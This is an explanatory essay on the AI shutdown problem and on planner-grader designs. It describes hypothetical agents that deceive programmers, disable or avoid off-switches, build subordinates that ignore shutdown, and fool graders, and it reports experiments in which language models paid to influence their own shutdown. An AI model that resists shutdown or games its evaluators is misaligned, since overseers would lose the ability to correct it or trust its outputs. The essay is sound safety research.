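Soares and colleagues turned this idea into a small mathematical model. An agent takes a first action, a₁. The programmers then either press the shutdown button or don't. The agent observes the result, o, and takes a second action, a₂. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, Uₙ, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down, Uₛ. They want to combine the two into a single function, U. The agent should shut down when they press the button, but should neither prevent nor cause a press. Any machines it builds should also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should maximize Uₙ.

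The simplest combination gives the agent a fixed reward for shutting down. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can reduce that probability to 0.1 by deceiving them, but this lowers the value of normal operation to 9. If shutting down is worth 2, the expected value of honesty is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and that of deception is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so the agent deceives them. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent would rather accept the same loss to raise the probability of a press to 0.9, because the expected value is then 18.9 instead of 15. It might deliberately do harm so that the programmers press the button.

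In this example, the agent behaves well if the reward for shutdown lies between 7.75 and 10.25. If a more capable agent gives up only 0.01 instead of 1 to manipulate the programmers, the safe range becomes a hundred times narrower. Soares and colleagues note that the reward must come closer to the exact value as the agent gives up less to manipulate people. A fixed reward can therefore meet at best the bounded version, with a safe range that narrows as the agent improves relative to the people it might manipulate.

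Utility indifference replaces the fixed reward with a correction that the agent recalculates for each first action:

U(a₁, o, a₂) = Uₙ(a₁, o, a₂) if the programmers do not press the button

U(a₁, o, a₂) = Uₛ(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if they do

f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | no press; a₁] − E[Uₛ | press; a₁]

Here E[Uₙ | no press; a₁] is the normal utility the agent expects after action a₁ if nobody presses the button. The correction f adds that amount and subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutting down. The press and no-press cases then have the same expected utility, so the agent won't sacrifice any utility to make a press more or less likely. After a press, the agent still shuts down properly, because f depends only on the first action and cannot affect its choice of the second.

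Soares and colleagues found two serious failures. The agent has no incentive to keep shutdown working in the machines it builds. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a construction site. Software that stops the machinery on command gives a normal utility of 99, and software that ignores the command gives 100 but would score −1,000 under Uₛ after a press. The correction cancels the −1,000 and pays the agent 100 in its place, so it chooses the software that ignores the command. Arbital's *Utility indifference* asks for an AI that wants to preserve the switch and its behaviour even when it can modify itself, and this agent would not give up a single point to do so. (Armstrong had a version that avoids this failure, but his agent still acts as if it had false beliefs, and so takes bad gambles.)

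The agent also has an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a tiny arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected normal utility given no press is then 10, and the correction gives the agent the same 10 after a press. So it builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't make heads more likely.

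An arm that presses the agent's own shutdown button is harmless, but a more capable planner has more ways to get itself shut down. If it couldn't reach the button, it could commit itself to destructive acts whenever something disappoints it, so that the programmers shut it down in those cases. And if it realized that the programmers would shut it down when it received what it considers very good news, it would have an incentive to change them. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the news problem. They expected the problem with subordinate machines to be harder, because it comes from the same compensation that makes the agent indifferent.

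Utility indifference therefore fails the strong version. The AGI no longer searches for ways to prevent a press as such, but it still searches for ways to make presses coincide with bad luck.

### Ranking shutdown above the task

Designers could instead rank the two goals, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh obeying a shutdown command. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes a lexicographic order, in which the agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the shutdown command and considers the task only to break ties.

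*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) likewise separates the safety terms from the task reward, and offers a proof that the higher-ranked terms dominate even when the agent's estimates contain errors. Its definition of corrigibility requires any agents the AI builds to respect shutdown commands too, which utility indifference does not ensure.

Soares and colleagues had already pointed out a difficulty with ranking. An agent that preserved its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. If the agent ranks the probability of complying first, any tiny increase in that probability outweighs the whole task. If it gives top rank only to obeying commands it has already received, it has no top-ranked reason to keep the receiver working. A designer has to find something in between and specify how much checking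 is enough.

These proofs also assume that an agent maximizes the function its designers wrote down. A developer who trains a neural network on such a function still has to show that the network learned to pursue it.

### The off-switch game

Soares and colleagues tried to make an agent accept shutdown regardless of what it believed about its goals. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead gives the agent a reason to want the switch. Its robot tries to maximize what a particular human values but isn't sure what that is, so it treats a press of the off-switch as information about those values.

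The robot is considering an action worth u to the human. It can act at once, bypassing the human, and get u. It can switch itself off and get 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. A rational human allows the action when u is positive and switches the robot off when u is negative.

Suppose the action is worth +10 or −8 with equal probability. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 on average. If the robot defers, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot gains 4 by leaving its off-switch alone. In general, the gain from deferring to a rational human, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

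Δ = min{ E[u | u > 0] × P(u > 0), E[−u | u < 0] × P(u < 0) }

which here gives min{5, 4} = 4. It can never be negative, since a rational human's decision cannot make the robot's expected result worse.

To apply the strong version, suppose the component that estimates human values becomes arbitrarily capable. The robot grows more certain about u, and its reason to defer disappears. The table shows this happening as the robot becomes surer that the action is worth +10. The last column assumes the human chooses wrongly 5% of the time.

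| Robot's probability that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a rational human | Gain from deferring | Gain if the human errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.55 |
| 90% | 8.20 | 9.00 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.90 | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

With a perfectly rational human, a certain robot has no reason to defer and no reason not to. With a human who sometimes errs, it does better to disable the switch once it is about 94% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off-switch. They model human error differently from the table, with mistakes more likely when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about u is a bell curve with mean μ and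 variance σ², they find that

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

where π′ measures how much more readily the human allows an action as its value rises, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The σ² term is what the robot gains from the human's information, and it vanishes as the uncertainty does. The other term is what the robot would lose if the human's corrections were as random as lightning. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

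Designers can't solve this by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot that could learn about human values in other ways might disable the switch, gather the information it needed, and then decide whether to act.

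A robot may be limited in what it can learn by watching people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) includes a lemma for cases where every action that suits one goal also suits another. For example, someone walking to the kitchen may want tea or coffee, and even a perfect reasoner who sees only the walk can't be sure which. The robot then stays somewhat uncertain, so it may still have some reason to defer. But designers can't rely on this, because a capable robot can look for evidence elsewhere.

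Losing the incentive to defer is harmless if the robot has learned the right values, because the human then has nothing to correct, but it is dangerous if the robot is certain of the wrong values.

### A robot with a mistake in its objective

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases of that kind. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a human's goals by interacting with the human. Carey assumes the programmers may have made a mistake in the formula the robot uses to turn what it learns into values.

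In his example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows which value θ has, but the robot considers both equally likely until the human gives it advice. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error and the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead. It then prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so the human's advice cannot change its choice. In half of these cases, or 5% of all cases, θ is 1 and the result is a loss of 50. This contributes −2.5 to the average, and because no other case can bring more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does.

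Adding an off-switch that the robot can ignore does not help. The faulty robot expects a positive result either way, so it ignores the instruction to shut down and the −2.5 remains. It may still be uncertain about θ, but it doesn't consider the possibility that its formula is wrong.

Carey then supposes that the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown commands. The human can now order the safe action first and a shutdown afterwards. A robot that works properly takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one heads for the risky option and shuts down on the way, earning 0. The average becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the switch blocks only one route to the risky option, and a better planner can find another. If a path avoids the button, the faulty robot takes it, and the −2.5 returns.

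Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve the problem either. A large reward makes even a correctly working robot shut down, so it never does anything useful. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would have received by continuing, the result depends on tiny side effects. The robot will accept shutdown if avoiding the button leaves it slightly worse off, but not if it gains slightly, perhaps by using the button's parts for something else.

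Carey also considers a robot that obeys the human for a trial period to test whether its model predicts the human's choices. If the model fails the test, the robot defers permanently. But if the model treats two different actions as the same, the robot cannot detect when it predicts the wrong one, so its predictions appear perfect. If one of those actions is shutting down, the robot passes the trial and may ignore shutdown commands forever.

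Soares and colleagues had made a similar point with a robot that maximizes people's inner satisfaction. The robot might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and would have an incentive to find out, but it would still resist anyone who wanted to stop it from drugging people.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem is correct under its assumptions, but Carey's cases violate the assumption that the robot interprets the evidence properly. Carey concludes that shutdown should not depend on the robot's entire objective being free of mistakes. He recommends a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the robot when it receives a shutdown command. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and some small incentive to keep it, even if the programmers have made large mistakes elsewhere. He thinks such a design is quite feasible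 within the framework, though he doesn't provide one.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Elliott Thornley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proved that, under a set of plausible-looking conditions, an agent will choose to prevent shutdown if it thinks it can do more good while running, and to cause shutdown if it thinks the opposite. Theorems of this kind also assume that the agent has complete preferences, meaning that it can rank any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley seeks safety by proposing to train agents with incomplete preferences.

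POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is everything the agent does until it shuts down. Under POST, the agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, so it can still try to do its job well. It has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, and when it can choose how long to run, it chooses at random.

An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be unsafe, but real agents seldom choose a lifetime directly. They choose between actions that make shutdown at various times more or less likely. Thornley proves that POST and some other conditions together imply neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives something up just to shift probability between longer and shorter lifetimes. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) compare an agent without this property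 to a person who chooses to settle a question by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin. They expect the training of advanced agents to eliminate such self-defeating behaviour.

This proposal has an advantage over the off-switch game because it does not require the agent to have good values. Thornley and colleagues intend it as a second line of defence in case the agent has learned the wrong goals. They also think POST is easier to train reliably than good values, because trajectory length is easy to observe and the condition is simple.

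An unlimited planner might violate one of Thornley and colleagues' assumptions. They assume that an agent that resists shutdown could always have allowed it and done at least as well at every possible lifetime, and better at some. The difference can be tiny, so the argument still holds if the planner finds ways to resist that sacrifice less. But it fails if resistance brings a side benefit. In Carey's example, dismantling the button frees a useful part, so a neutral agent may dismantle the button.

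### Testing the proposal

To train for POST, Thornley and colleagues place a simple agent in the same small grid many times and reduce its reward for lifetimes it has already chosen often. In run i, a coin of value c brings the reward

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant of 0.9, N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length. Suppose there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the short one in all of its first four runs. In the fifth, the multiplier is 0.9² = 0.81 for another short run and 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 for a long one. The agent cannot tell which run it is in, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as it can.

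In the main test, a run ended after four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The agent could reach a coin worth 2 in a short run and one worth 3 in a long run. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with their method and ten with an ordinary reward, each for 131,072 runs. They measured neutrality on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing each equally often. Their agents scored 0.99, while the ordinary agents scored 0.20 because they nearly always pressed the button. They also measured usefulness, the share of the available coin value that an agent collected for the length it chose. Their agents scored 0.90 and the ordinary agents scored 0.94.

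Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks, including language models, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The first version, from April, reported near-maximum neutrality for a fine-tuned language model. In an update dated 7 October 2026, they explained that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of those results, and reported new experiments with larger models and the options in random order.

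The new experiments used four language models trained on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt described a task and asked the model to choose when it would shut down and how good its work would be. On unfamiliar tasks, these models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, while models with ordinary training scored at most 0.06. Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above.

Cullen and colleagues then tested whether the models would give up some of their score to influence their shutdown, something the models had not been trained to avoid. In one prompt, the model has a 65% chance of being shut down early, when its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, when its work would score 9. It can spend time on a script that changes the chances to 25% and 75%, but its work would then score only 1 or 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would refuse to write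 it because it lowers the score at each shutdown time. In a follow-up test, influencing shutdown brought a smaller gain.

| Model | Paid to influence shutdown, ordinary training | Paid, POST training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, POST training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
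| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The training moved every model in the right direction, and probably not just by making its answers more random. Added randomness would push the rates towards 50%, but two of the models fell below 50% when the gain was small. The trained models still gave something up to influence shutdown in 66% to 93% of their answers on the main test, whereas a neutral model would never do so. The safety argument depends on a model that learns POST also becoming neutral, and these models became only partly neutral. They were also answering written questions about hypothetical shutdowns, which is much easier to study than an agent with real ways to keep itself running. Cullen and colleagues cite many recent experiments in which leading models resisted shutdown or correction in toy settings. *ShutdownMod* (2026) gives a method for turning any record of an agent's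 work into a shutdown test.

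## A planner whose plans are scored by a grader

In many designs for a safe AI, a planner proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the system carries out the plan with the highest score. The grader seems like a natural safety measure because it can reject a bad plan before anything happens, whereas an off-switch can only stop an AI that is already acting.

But as the proposer and checker example showed, a planner that becomes much more capable than its grader can win approval for a plan whose flaws the grader misses. Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued in 2022 that this makes it a mistake to have a grader score a planner's plans.

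### What the planner is looking for

In Turner and Baker's example, designers want an AI to make diamonds. They have to find a grader that accurately predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, then train a planner to propose the plans this grader rates most highly. If the training works perfectly, the planner pursues a high score, and pursues diamonds only as a way to raise that score. It therefore searches for plans that fool the grader, and prefers a plan that produces no diamonds if the grader gives it an enormous score.

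Turner and Baker compare this to a mother who can choose what her son, who is misbehaving at school, will care about. She can make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well (they call this son "evaluation-child"), or about working hard and behaving well ("value-child").

The two act alike at first, because working is the easiest way to earn a good evaluation. As evaluation-child comes to understand his mother better, he learns that she has a crush on his gym teacher. His mental model of her now gives slightly better ratings to plans that keep him near the gym, so he works less and tries harder to be near the teacher. When he is much cleverer, he examines the model as if it were a computer program and finds that it returns ten million if he writes a certain string of symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees. A good day at school used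 to earn an eight or a nine. Value-child may be just as clever by then, but he has no reason to write the symbols, because writing them isn't hard work.

The argument is about what motivates the finished agent, so it doesn't cover every use of scores. Developers can score an AI's behaviour during training without producing an AI that cares about scores. Similarly, someone might think of five ways to spend the day with his brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. He is using a grader, but he isn't trying to find whatever plan would get the highest fun rating. A planner also doesn't have to tamper with any equipment to exploit a grader. The grader could be a hypothetical Albert Einstein who rates each plan after thinking about it for a while, and a plan could still exploit weaknesses in his judgement.

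Turner and Baker say that this arrangement violates the non-adversarial principle, and they cite Yudkowsky's toaster with the refrigerator inside. The planner's search succeeds when it fools the grader, the grader has to avoid being fooled, and the designers are betting that the grader will win. They also observe that a secure grader doesn't seem easier to build for simple goals, such as planting flowers or moving one strawberry. They take this as a sign that the difficulty comes from the arrangement rather than the complexity of human values. This is a judgement, not an experimental result, but there is good reason to believe it, because the grader has to assess plans, and a planner can pursue even a very simple goal through a very complicated plan.

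In a follow-up essay, Turner agreed that a grader cannot be fooled if it gives 1 to a single, exactly specified plan and 0 to everything else. But the designers must then already know the plan they want, and the problem returns when they ask for one they could not have thought of. He also expected little trouble from Christiano's approval agents when they choose among a handful of actions. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expected that some possible texts would fool the overseer and that a capable agent would find them.

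### How much searching is too much

The gym teacher illustrates the optimizer's curse, which is that choosing the highest-scored of many options tends to pick one whose score is too high. The effect is mild when there are few options. Turner and Baker imagine someone who chooses among three research projects and is grumpy while considering the best one. He may pick the wrong project, but the mistake wouldn't be catastrophic. With more options, the choice selects more strongly for errors. Statisticians can correct for this by marking down very high scores according to how unreliable they are. But they need to know how large the errors tend to be, and a wide enough search will find the plans for which that estimate is wrong.

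A small example shows how quickly the effect can take over. Suppose one plan in a million fools the grader, scoring 100 although it is worth −50. The grader scores every other plan correctly, and those plans are worth anything from 0 to 10 with equal probability. The planner draws n plans at random, and the system carries out the one with the highest score. The probability that at least one of them fools the grader is

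1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

and any such plan wins, because no honest plan scores above 10.

| Plans considered | Probability that the winner fools the grader | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 18.6 | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | 66.9 | −27.9 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 100.0 | −50.0 |

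The system does best when it considers about 400 plans. Beyond about 87,000, it does worse than picking one at random. The scores keep rising throughout, so anyone watching only the scores would think the system was steadily improving. Small-scale tests would not reveal much either, because a hundred runs of the 1,000-plan search would have a 90% chance of showing no failures.

A better grader lets the planner consider more plans at the same risk. If one plan in a billion fools the grader instead of one in a million, the planner can consider a thousand times as many. But if any such plan exists, a large enough search will find it, so the design fails the strong version. It can meet the bounded version if its designers can state both the size of the search and the share of plans that fool the grader.

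Assuming that plans are drawn at random is also optimistic. A planner that understands the grader can directly construct a plan that fools it, and the rarity of such plans then offers little protection.

### When more searching still helps

All the fooling plans in this example are terrible. The result can be very different if the grader's errors have nothing to do with how good a plan is. Let V be a plan's true value and X the grader's error, so that the score is U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero. A plan with score t then has an expected true value of

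E[V | U = t] = t × Cov(U, V)/Var(U) = t × Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X))

If the plans' true values and the grader's errors both have a variance of 1, then on average half of a plan's score is its true value. The top-scoring plan of 1,000 scores about 4.6 on average and has a true value of about 2.3. The top-scoring plan of 10 million scores about 7.5 and has a true value of about 3.7. The larger search makes the optimizer's curse worse, because the score exceeds the true value by 3.7 instead of 2.3, but it also finds a better plan. Even if the errors are spread three times as widely as the values, a tenth of the score is true value on average, and further search still tends to find better plans.

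Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this stays true depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

The normal distribution has a light tail. Fewer than 1% of the draws that are more than 4 standard deviations above the mean are also more than 5 above it. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Formally, X is heavy-tailed if e^(sx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive s. For example, if an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x ≥ 1, then 97% of the errors above 100 are also above 101.

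*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the earlier essay by Thomas and Kwa from which the paper grew, explains why this matters. If value and error are both normally distributed, extremes of either are very rare, so a high score most likely comes from a moderate amount of each. If errors are heavy-tailed, a high score most likely comes from one enormous error on an ordinary plan. Raising the required score then selects for larger errors rather than better plans.

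The next table gives the average true value of plans that reach a minimum score. True value is normally distributed with a variance of 1 in both columns. The error is normally distributed with a variance of 1 in one column and follows the 1/x³ rule in the other.

| Minimum score | True value, normal error | True value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
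| 30 | 15.0 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.03 |

A plan picked at random is worth 0 on average, so with heavy-tailed errors a little selection helps but a lot undoes the gain. A planner also reaches the scores where this happens much sooner than the table suggests. About one plan in a thousand scores 10 or more with heavy-tailed errors, compared with only about one in a trillion with normal errors.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the gain vanishes completely in the limit, so that

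E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

if value and error are independent and the following conditions hold:

1. The average true value is finite.
2. The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. For large x, the sum of two independent errors exceeds x about twice as often as a single error does, because one of the two is nearly always responsible for the whole amount.
3. The tail of the value is sufficiently lighter than the tail of the error. For some p greater than 1, tᵖ × P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero.

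In their proof, they examine how the distribution of V changes when we keep only plans that score at least t. A plan of value v is kept if its error X is large enough to raise its score to t, which happens with probability P(X > t − v). They choose a boundary h(t) that grows slowly with t and divide the possible values into four ranges.

- Between −h(t) and h(t) lie nearly all plans. The tail of the error is so flat that each of them has almost the same chance of surviving, so the selection barely changes their average.
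- Below −h(t), plans are rare to begin with, and they need an even larger error to survive.
- Between h(t) and t − h(t), a plan needs a fairly high value and a fairly large error together, which is much less likely than one enormous error.
- Above t − h(t), a plan earns its score almost entirely on merit. Such a plan is worth about t, so even a few of them could raise the average. Condition 3 makes their share shrink faster than 1/t, and so their contribution disappears.

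The average therefore settles at E[V], where it was before any selection.

If the grader's errors are light-tailed, so that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero, and value has a finite average but no upper limit, the expected true value of the selected plans grows without limit as t rises. A fixed grader can therefore guide an unlimited search safely when its errors are independent and light-tailed.

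One reader of the essay objected to the word "catastrophic", arguing that a search that leaves people no better off than before has done them no harm. Thomas and Kwa answered that they were thinking of "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network completely losing one skill while learning another. They added that an average outcome may not be harmless, because a random plan that does little when it comes from a weak machine might put the whole world into a random state if a superintelligence carried it out.

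### When the errors favour bad plans

The mathematics so far assumes that the grader's errors are independent of how good a plan is, which another reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* found implausible. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more mannequins than people. Similarly, an expert's opinion of a research proposal is usually informative unless the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. In these cases, the errors are concentrated on plans that do something bad. Kwa and colleagues agree that independence seems to fail in practice.

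*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which too much optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Independent, heavy-tailed errors lead to the weak form, while the plans that scored 100 but were worth −50 led to the strong form.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what can happen without independence. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error, and c the covariance between them. If value and error are jointly normal, the average true value of plans scoring above m grows like

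(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m

They require a to be greater than b, which makes the fraction positive, so more search always helps. If a is smaller than b, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 it is −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers true value by a quarter of a point. Hard search can therefore do harm even when no distribution has a heavy tail, but only if the grader's errors are larger than the differences it should be measuring and tend to favour the worse plans.

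They also give an example with heavy-tailed errors. No plan is worth less than 0, the average plan is worth 1, and large errors fall mostly on plans of low value. As the required score m rises, the true value falls towards 0 at the rate (η/m)^(k−1), where η is the smallest possible error and k is larger for a lighter tail. With η = 1 and k = 3, plans that score above 30 are worth only about 0.001. With k = 4, they are worth about a thirtieth as much. A lighter tail therefore makes the outcome worse in these cases, although it made the outcome safer when errors were independent.

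Making the grader more accurate can make the selected plans worse. Kwa and colleagues consider values with a variance of 1 and normal errors with a variance of 4. If every plan is subject to these errors, more search raises the expected true value of the selected plans without limit. Suppose the grader becomes perfectly accurate about plans with values above 1 or below −1, but keeps its old errors for the mediocre plans in between. The expected true value then levels off at 1, because only mediocre plans can be overrated, and a very high score is far more likely to come from a large error than from a very high true value. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the selection still favours the best of the mediocre plans, whose values are close to 1.

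In the same paper, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are neural networks trained to score text as people would. For one of them, they collected 16,000 texts from an ordinary language model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. The same grader's scores for random strings of text were more ambiguous, and a computer search for high-scoring strings found no extreme scores. They could try only a tiny share of the possible strings, and the scores give only indirect evidence about the errors. Light tails alone have not prevented models trained against such graders from getting worse, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the errors depend on quality.

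An unlimited search against a fixed grader is therefore fatal if the grader greatly overrates some harmful plans and the planner can find them more easily than good plans that score just as high. If the errors are heavy-tailed but unrelated to value, the search is merely useless, as long as an average plan is harmless. The search is beneficial if large errors are rare enough and no more common among bad plans than among good ones.

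A capable planner makes the fatal case more likely, because it can study the grader and put effort into persuading it rather than into the task. Capping the score rules out enormous errors but doesn't remove the danger. Turner and Baker expect that if a grader's maximum score is 1, many bad plans will also receive a 1.

### Improving the grader along with the planner

Designers who accept that a fixed grader will eventually fail might improve it each time they improve the planner. Turner and Baker don't think this helps. Supporters of the idea say that judging a plan is easier than devising one, but Turner and Baker reply that this no longer holds when the planner knows how the grader works and designs its plans to defeat it. They suspect that a human grader would not be safe even against an equally able human planner who wanted only high ratings, and they see no reason for the grader's chances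 to improve as both become more capable. In his follow-up, Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that nobody will do so even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the planner.

The claim that improving the grader along with the planner doesn't help is too strong, as the one-in-a-million example shows. The risk there depends on the number of plans considered multiplied by the share of plans that fool the grader. If the planner considers ten times as many plans and the improved grader is fooled by a tenth as large a share, the risk per decision does not change. The risk is 0.1% for a search of 1,000 plans, and it stays there as the search grows if the grader improves at the same rate. If the grader doesn't improve, it is almost certain to be fooled once the search reaches 10 million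 plans.

A grader that only keeps pace with the planner may still not be enough. At a 0.1% chance per decision of carrying out a plan that fools the grader, the system has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 decisions, so the grader would have to improve faster than the planner if the system is to run for a long time. A planner that constructs its plans deliberately would be harder to keep up with than one that draws them at random. Turner and Baker offer no measurements of which side improves faster, and their percentages are personal estimates. Their argument does establish that when both improve together, the planner keeps looking for ways to fool the grader, even while the grader is catching them.

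They also consider and reject several other repairs. Designers could penalize the planner for thinking about the grader's weaknesses, but they would have to read its thoughts, and the component that read them might be fooled too. Designers could accept any plan that scores above some threshold, but such a plan might still involve building a dangerous superintelligence. Or they could draw at random from the better plans, as a quantilizer does, but they would need to know which pool of plans was mostly safe.

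### An agent that values the thing itself

Turner and Baker's alternative is to build value-child, an agent whose planner isn't trying to get a high score from a grader. Turner's follow-up describes in detail how such an agent might think. Value-child arrives at school, and his friends start talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays with them, he will daydream about the game during his mathematics class. He cares about working hard, so the prediction bothers him, and he traces the problem to the conversation. He asks his planner for a way to get away from his friends, makes an excuse about a homework problem and leaves.

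Value-child evaluates plans, but he asks his planner for a way to get away from his friends rather than for the plan he would rate most highly. A perfect search for a way to leave a conversation is fairly harmless. If he had asked for the most highly rated of all possible plans, he would have needed to protect his judgement against everything the search might return.

This protects value-child from deliberately fooling himself, but he can still make mistakes. One of Turner's correspondents pointed out that value-child might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him work harder, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed. He claimed only that value-child does not go looking for plans that he overrates, and that an intelligent agent would generally want to avoid them.

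Turner also conceded that conflict could reappear inside such an agent. Suppose one part of a person wants luxury goods and another wants to help people. The first part might propose buying a golden laptop and stress that the purchase will stimulate the economy, to win the second part's support. The first part is then acting as a planner and the second as its grader. Turner expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to settle such conflicts by some internal agreement, but this is a hope about future agents. To apply the check to value-child, a designer would have to treat each of value-child's desires as a component and ask what would happen if it alone became arbitrarily persuasive.

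*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, draws a similar distinction for projects that use one AI to help align another. FAR AI worries most about flaws in the helper, because the main system may learn to exploit them and so become misaligned. If the main system is already aligned, it is not necessarily dangerous just because someone could fool it. Evaluation-child's model of his mother corresponds to the flawed helper, and value-child to the aligned system that others could still fool.

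### Must an agent's values withstand its own planner?

Researchers took up the same question in a 2023 online discussion, which began when one of them asked why a powerful AI's safety properties should have to be adversarially robust, or able to withstand deliberate attempts to break them. The questioner could see why a public chatbot needs this, since some of its users are trying to break it, but argued that imagining an AI attacking its own safety properties assumes that someone has already built it wrongly.

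One participant replied that the attacker is the planner. He described an agent made of three neural networks: one proposes actions, one predicts their consequences and one estimates how good those consequences are. The agent searches possible futures for the one with the highest estimate. Together, the search and the first two networks are looking for futures that the third network overrates, although nobody intended this. Another participant made the same point with a role-playing game. The game master plans a series of battles, but the players discover that under his rules, mixing bread, garlic and healing potion causes an explosion that kills every enemy. The players are trying hard to win under rules with a loophole, and they have nothing against the game master.

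An optimist about designs like value-child objected that a planner is a tool the rest of the agent uses for its own purposes. When people plan how to get to a bar or win a promotion, they seldom ask which imaginable plan would most excite them. Someone who wants to make a million dollars does not look for a way to convince himself that he has made it. An agent that knew its judgement was fallible would have even less reason to search for inputs that exploit it.

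Much of the debate was about "liemonds", hypothetical fakes that are much easier to make than diamonds and that the agent's values count as diamonds. A pessimist argued that a capable agent would notice that it could make far more liemonds than diamonds with the same resources, and would switch to them. The switch would cause no internal conflict, since the agent would be doing extremely well by its own values.

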